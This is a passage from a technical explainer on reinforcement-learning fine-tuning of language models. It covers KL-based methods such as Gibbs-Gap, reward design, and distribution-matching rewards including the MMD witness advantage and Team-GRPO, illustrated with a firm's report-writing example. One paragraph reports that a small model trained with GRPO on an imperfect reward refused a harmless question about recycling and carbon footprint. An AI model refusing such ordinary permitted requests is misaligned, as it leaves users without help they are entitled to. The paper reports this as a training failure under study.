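If the outputs are sampled from π itself, C is 1 and the two sides are equal. The average of exp(R/β) is then Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), the constant that normalises π\*, and the rest of J becomes β KL(π ‖ π\*). For other behaviour policies, J is the average of a quantity that is never negative, and averaging over π instead of π_b can increase that average by at most a factor of C.

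Suppose the firm gives replies A, B and C a reward of 1 and D a reward of 0, with β = 0.5 and the untrained model as the reference. The loss is then 0.150, so the reverse KL between the model and the target is exactly 0.30 nats. The trainer cannot measure this divergence from exemplars alone, but can compute it here because the reward determines π\* for every output, up to a constant.

The bound applies to averages over all possible outputs, but training uses small groups. The logarithm of a small group's average tends to be too low, so the expected group loss is below J. In this example, the expected loss is 0.091 for groups of two and 0.140 for groups of eight. Using a group loss in the bound could therefore make the policy look closer to the target than it is. Training also discards groups whose rewards are all equal, which changes the average again.

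C can be very large for long texts. If some 1,000-token output gains just 0.01 nats per token relative to the behaviour policy, C is at least e^10, or about 22,000. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this and prove other guarantees that concern reward instead of KL. One covers finite groups with rewards between 0 and 1. For groups of eight outputs sampled from the reference policy, the trained policy's average reward is at least the average reward of the best of seven reference outputs, minus both β ln 8 and C times the expected group loss.

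A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 46.6% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with Gibbs-Gap and 42.6% with GRPO. AGRO, which minimises the variance of the same adjusted reward, reached 45.1%. Gibbs-Gap also lost less accuracy than GRPO when trained on older data. With 128 updates between fresh samples, it still scored 46.4%, while GRPO fell to 39.0%.

These results depended on replacing the reference with the current policy every 160 updates. With a fixed reference, Gibbs-Gap scored 33.0%, well below GRPO. At β = 0.01, the fixed target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^100, so the target was not too close to the reference. Training must have failed to reach it, even though the loss measures the distance to it. Replacing the reference also moves the target. If each of the 50 stages had reached its target exactly, the result would have been the same as a single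 stage with β = 0.0002, far from the policy that the original penalty describes.

### What would have to replace the reward

Both methods build their target from a reward that the trainer can compute for any output, which a firm with a folder of reports does not have. Like GRPO, they learn nothing from fresh samples when all the rewards are equal.

For π\* to equal the ideal policy p, the reward would have to be

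r(y) = β ln [ p(y) / π_ref(y) ]

plus any constant for the prompt. With β = 1 and the untrained model as the reference, these are the scores that the contrastive loss and the AIRL critic try to learn. They are not marks for quality, so the partners' marks out of ten could not take their place.

The size of these rewards matters as much as their order. Doubling them has the same effect as setting β to 0.5 in the contrastive loss, which makes the policy write B more often than A. Group normalisation rescales the rewards differently in each group, so it would distort the target even if the trainer had learned the density ratio perfectly.

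A learned reward also introduces errors. If β = 1 and the learned reward is within ε of the correct value for every output, the policy's reverse KL from the ideal policy exceeds its reverse KL from the estimated target by at most 2ε. Gibbs-Gap's bound limits only the KL from the estimated target, and five exemplars cannot guarantee that ε is small.

Haldar and colleagues show how badly a group-relative method can perform with an imperfect reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using a reward model trained on public preference data. After GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, GRPO reached 38.2 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 16.8 with the smaller one.

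They also tested their own loss based on reverse KL, using the reward model, a set of preferred and rejected answers, or both in equal parts.

| Training signal | 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 47.7 | 32.5 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 63.9 | 57.1 |
| Both | 66.3 | 55.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the answers themselves. Adding the reward model helped the larger model slightly and made the smaller one slightly worse.

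## Keeping the spread of acceptable outputs

As earlier sections showed, a reward for single replies cannot specify a mixture of replies, and GRPO almost eliminates replies that score slightly but reliably lower than the best one. Training for a mixture requires a reward that depends on how often the model writes each reply.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which the prompt states the distribution and the model has to sample from it. Language models are bad at this. When told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, answered "heads" with probability 0.678. It could interpret the prompts, since it could name the distribution and its parameters for at least 90% of the targets in five common families.

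Arabi and colleagues measure the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 1. For the untrained model in the four-reply example, it is half of 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.3.

### One reward for the whole group

The obvious reward gives every output in a group the same score, based on how far the group's frequencies are from the target. Suppose the target is the firm's ideal policy and the model writes A, A, B and D. The frequencies are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, and their distance from the target is 0.25. Each output gets a reward of −0.25, which is also the group mean, so all four advantages are zero. The better group A, A, B, C has a distance of only 0.05, but its advantages are also zero, so the model learns nothing from either group.

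A trainer can restore a signal by scoring several groups of outputs for one prompt and subtracting the mean score across groups. Arabi and colleagues tried this with four groups of 64, but the resulting reward can favour dropping rare outcomes altogether. Maximising it minimises the expected distance between the target and a sample of 64 outputs, which is above zero even for a perfect model. For example, if one outcome has probability 0.9 and 64 rare ones share the rest, the expected distance is 0.106 when the model samples correctly and 0.100 when it always produces the common outcome.

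### The witness advantage

A better signal tells each output whether the model writes its kind too often or too rarely. Arabi and colleagues derive one from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest gap that any test function of limited size can show between its averages under two distributions. The function that shows the largest gap is the witness function. How MMD limits the size of a function depends on a kernel, a rule for how similar two outputs are. With a kernel of 1 for identical outcomes and 0 for all others, the squared MMD is

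Σ ( π(y) − p(y) )²

and the witness function is proportional to π(y) − p(y), the model's excess probability on y. Differentiating the squared MMD and reversing the sign gives

Σ 2 ( p(y) − π(y) ) ∇π(y) = average over the model's outputs of 2 ( p(y) − π(y) ) ∇ ln π(y)

Each sampled output should therefore have a weight of 2(p(y) − π(y)). The trainer knows p(y), because the prompt states it, and can estimate π(y) from the rest of the group. This gives the witness advantage:

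Aᵢ = 2 × ( p(yᵢ) − share of the other G − 1 outputs that equal yᵢ )

The estimate needs to leave out yᵢ itself. Counting an output towards its own frequency would bias the estimate by making every reply in the group look more common than it is.

For the group A, A, B, D, the advantages are as follows.

| Output | Target | Share of the other three | Witness advantage | After subtracting the mean |
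|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (twice) | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |

The update raises B, lowers D and leaves A almost unchanged. The weights before centring, averaged over many groups from the untrained model, are 0 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.2 for C and −0.6 for D.

The size of the advantage matters as well as its sign, so Arabi and colleagues don't divide by the group's standard deviation. They tested a version that keeps only the sign. In that version, with groups of 64, an outcome that should have a probability of 0.001 gets a positive expected advantage until the model gives it a probability of about 0.011. On Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes, the median total variation distance ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and at 0.10 with the full advantage.

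Before GRPO subtracts the group mean, the expected update is exactly the negative gradient of the squared MMD. Subtracting the mean adds a small push towards fewer kinds of output. Each output lowers the advantages of its copies, which lowers the group mean and so raises the output's own advantage relative to that mean. Common outputs have the most copies, so they gain the most. Arabi and colleagues prove that, for a model that can assign any probabilities to outputs, this push moves the optimum by at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation, where G is the group size. The bound is 0.016 for their groups of 64.

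### Results on seen and unseen distributions

Arabi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 80 targets from five families: biased coin, binomial, geometric, Poisson and Zipf. They then tested it on new parameters for those families and on 100 targets from five new families, such as the highest of several dice. The table shows median excess error, which is the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws. The first two rows leave out Zipf targets. The supervised method trains the model directly on the stated probabilities.

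| Test | Untrained | Supervised | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Supervised training fits the familiar families better but does a lot of damage elsewhere. The comparison is uneven, though, because the supervised run had a learning rate five times as high and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Arabi and colleagues accept that these settings partly explain its losses.

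Transfer to new families was uneven. The error fell from 0.606 to 0.139 on the logarithmic series but rose slightly, from 0.615 to 0.623, on the number of empty boxes after random allocation. Overall, it fell by 36%. The best method without training, which used knowledge of the answer to adjust the sampling temperature for each target, reduced it by 19%.

Adding a bonus for high entropy, which rewards variety for its own sake, raised the error on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663. The firm would have the same problem. It wants three kinds of report in particular proportions and no boilerplate, but a model can become more varied by writing more boilerplate.

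A second experiment comes closer to human preferences. Arabi and colleagues trained on urn draws and on survey answers from different countries, with the proportions stated in the prompt. The training removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on test prompts and 61% to 72% on an unseen task about book preferences. When the test prompts omitted the proportions and the model had to infer them from context, the training still removed 56% to 69%. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

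### When outputs compete with their own group

The witness advantage belongs to a class of rewards that depend on the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean changes what such rewards train the model to do.

With ordinary rewards, one output has no effect on the others' rewards, so their mean is a harmless baseline. Now suppose the reward is

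r(y) = 2p(y) − share of the other outputs that equal y

The average reward is a constant minus Σ (π(y) − p(y))², so maximising it would give the ideal policy. But each extra A lowers the reward of every other A in the group. For each output, the gradient of the group's total reward adds the output's expected reward and its effect on the others' rewards. GRPO compares the output with the others, so it subtracts that effect, with a weight of 1/(G − 1). An output therefore gains by lowering the others' rewards, which is why Gao and colleagues call it a tournament.

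When outputs are compared in groups of two, a bonus for being different has no effect, because either both outputs receive it or neither does, and it cancels. Two different good reports therefore get the same advantages as two copies of one good report. Groups of four keep a third of the bonus's proper weight and groups of eight keep three sevenths, but the fraction is below half for every group size.

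Gao and colleagues give formulas for the probabilities that training converges to if the model can represent any distribution. For the firm's target of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formulas give the following probabilities for A, B and C.

| Update | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the reward above | 1, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 |
| No group baseline | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | the same | the same |
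| Witness advantage minus group mean | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.28, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | the same | the same |

Team-GRPO is their correction. It credits each output with what it adds to the group:

Aₖ = R(group) − G/(G − 1) × R(group without yₖ)

Here R is the total reward of a set of outputs, computed as if that set were the whole group. The second term doesn't depend on yₖ, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the expected update. In the group A, A, B, D, the total reward is 1.93. Without B it would be 1.00, so B's advantage is 1.93 − 4/3 × 1.00, or 0.60. In a group of two, removing an output leaves only one, with nothing to compare it to, so the method estimates the second term from the remaining output and the rest of the batch.

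For a reward like this one, a trainer could instead keep GRPO and multiply the penalty for matching outputs by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), where G is the group size. This factor is 3 for groups of four. The fix doesn't work for groups of two, and it generally doesn't work when the reward multiplies an output's quality by its distance from the others.

### Survey answers by country

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions. Qwen3.5-9B answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the target was that country's distribution of answers. The table gives the squared error, Σ (π(y) − p(y))², on 510 questions held out from training. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

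| Update | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 0.131 | – | – |
| Witness advantage minus group mean | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

Training with GRPO in groups of two left the model much further from public opinion than it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of the trained model's samples gave the same answer.

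The bias that Arabi and colleagues derived for the witness advantage shows up with groups of four, where the witness advantage had an error 0.022 higher than Team-GRPO's (95% interval 0.015 to 0.029). With groups of eight, its error was no longer higher. The interval covers only the choice of test questions, and runs that differed only in their random seed could be as much as 0.042 apart, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But the pattern matches the theory, and the bias should be negligible for the groups of 64 that Arabi and colleagues used.

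### Penalties that preserve the starting model's variety

A trainer without a stated target can at least try to keep the variety the model already has. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual reverse-KL penalty with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or forward KL. Forward KL here penalises the new model for no longer producing the starting model's outputs.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, measures variety indirectly, because a model that repeats one approach gains little from extra attempts. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training to write database queries. Bird is the training task's own test set, and Spider is a different set of queries. The last column averages Pass@k over six mathematics tests, with k between 8 and 64.

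| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL preserve about the same spread of acceptable outputs on Bird, the training task. Forward KL does better on other tasks, by 5 points on Spider and more than 12 on mathematics. Training doesn't always lower Pass@k. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics, average Pass@k rose under every penalty, to 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward KL.

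The direction of the KL divergence may not explain the whole difference. The forward-KL penalty applies only to prompts that the starting model usually solved, and it uses that model's correct answers. This gives it the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on those answers, so some of the benefit may come from training on correct answers.

Preserving the starting model's variety is also different from matching the stakeholder's. Even without its boilerplate, the starting model would write B only about half as often as the firm wants, so a penalty that perfectly preserved its variety would also preserve that error. Pass@k would not reveal the error because it measures only whether any attempt succeeds, not the proportions of different outputs.

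### From counted outcomes to written reports

All the distribution-matching tests above have a finite list of outcomes and a known target. The firm has neither. No two reports in a group are identical, so the share of matching outputs is always zero, and the folder doesn't give p(y) for any report the model writes.

If the partners could state the proportions they want, a trainer could sort the model's reports into types A to D and use the witness advantage on the labels. That would control how often each type appears but not how good the reports within a type are.

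Arabi and colleagues suggest another route as future work, which is to represent the target by example responses and use a kernel that measures how similar two texts are. MMD allows this because its definition works with any kernel k. The witness advantage becomes

Aᵢ = 2 × [ average of k(yᵢ, exemplar) over the exemplars − average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over the other outputs ]

An output scores higher the more it resembles the exemplars and lower the more it resembles the other outputs in its group. The kernel measures this resemblance, so the scores depend heavily on which kernel is used. The formula doesn't use probabilities under the ideal policy, so it avoids the main obstacle to measuring KL.

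The kernel must first give a high similarity to two reports of the same kind even when their words differ. The firm has only one report per quarter, so the kernel would have to match this quarter's draft with an exemplar about different figures and events. A kernel based on exact wording would find almost no similarity between any two reports, and every advantage would be close to zero.

A kernel based on subject matter would fail in the opposite way, because all client reports, including boilerplate ones, discuss the same subjects. Suppose two reports of the same type have a similarity of 1 and two reports of different types have a similarity of 0.95. The advantages are then a twentieth of what they would be if different types had a similarity of 0, and noise in the similarities could easily swamp them. If the kernel could not distinguish A from D at all, a model that wrote each a quarter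 of the time would look ideal, because together they would make up half of its reports.

The kernel must also ignore differences that the partners don't care about, such as date formats. A trained critic can learn new such differences during training, whereas a fixed kernel reflects only what its designer built in. The hardest requirement is to account for judgement. The kernel would have to place a report that draws the right conclusion from the figures far from one that draws the wrong conclusion, even though the two may share nearly all their words and their whole structure.

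Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that a general measure of similarity can be useful for free text. They used Team-GRPO to reward answers to open-ended prompts for quality and for distance from the rest of the group, measured with a standard network that converts texts into vectors. With groups of two, the untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts, GRPO gave 2.65 and Team-GRPO gave 4.56. The average quality score of a single answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04 with GRPO and to 8.51 with Team-GRPO. Rewarding distance can therefore prevent a collapse in variety, although quality improved less than with GRPO. The experiment had no target distribution, so it doesn't test whether such distances could reproduce a particular mixture.

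Even a perfect kernel would not make up for a small folder of exemplars. If the five exemplars included no report of type C, the formula would treat every type C report as unwanted, as fine-tuning does. The partners could check a kernel before anyone trained with it by reading sets of three reports, including some boilerplate, and saying which two are most alike. The trainer could then count how often the kernel rates the same two as most similar.
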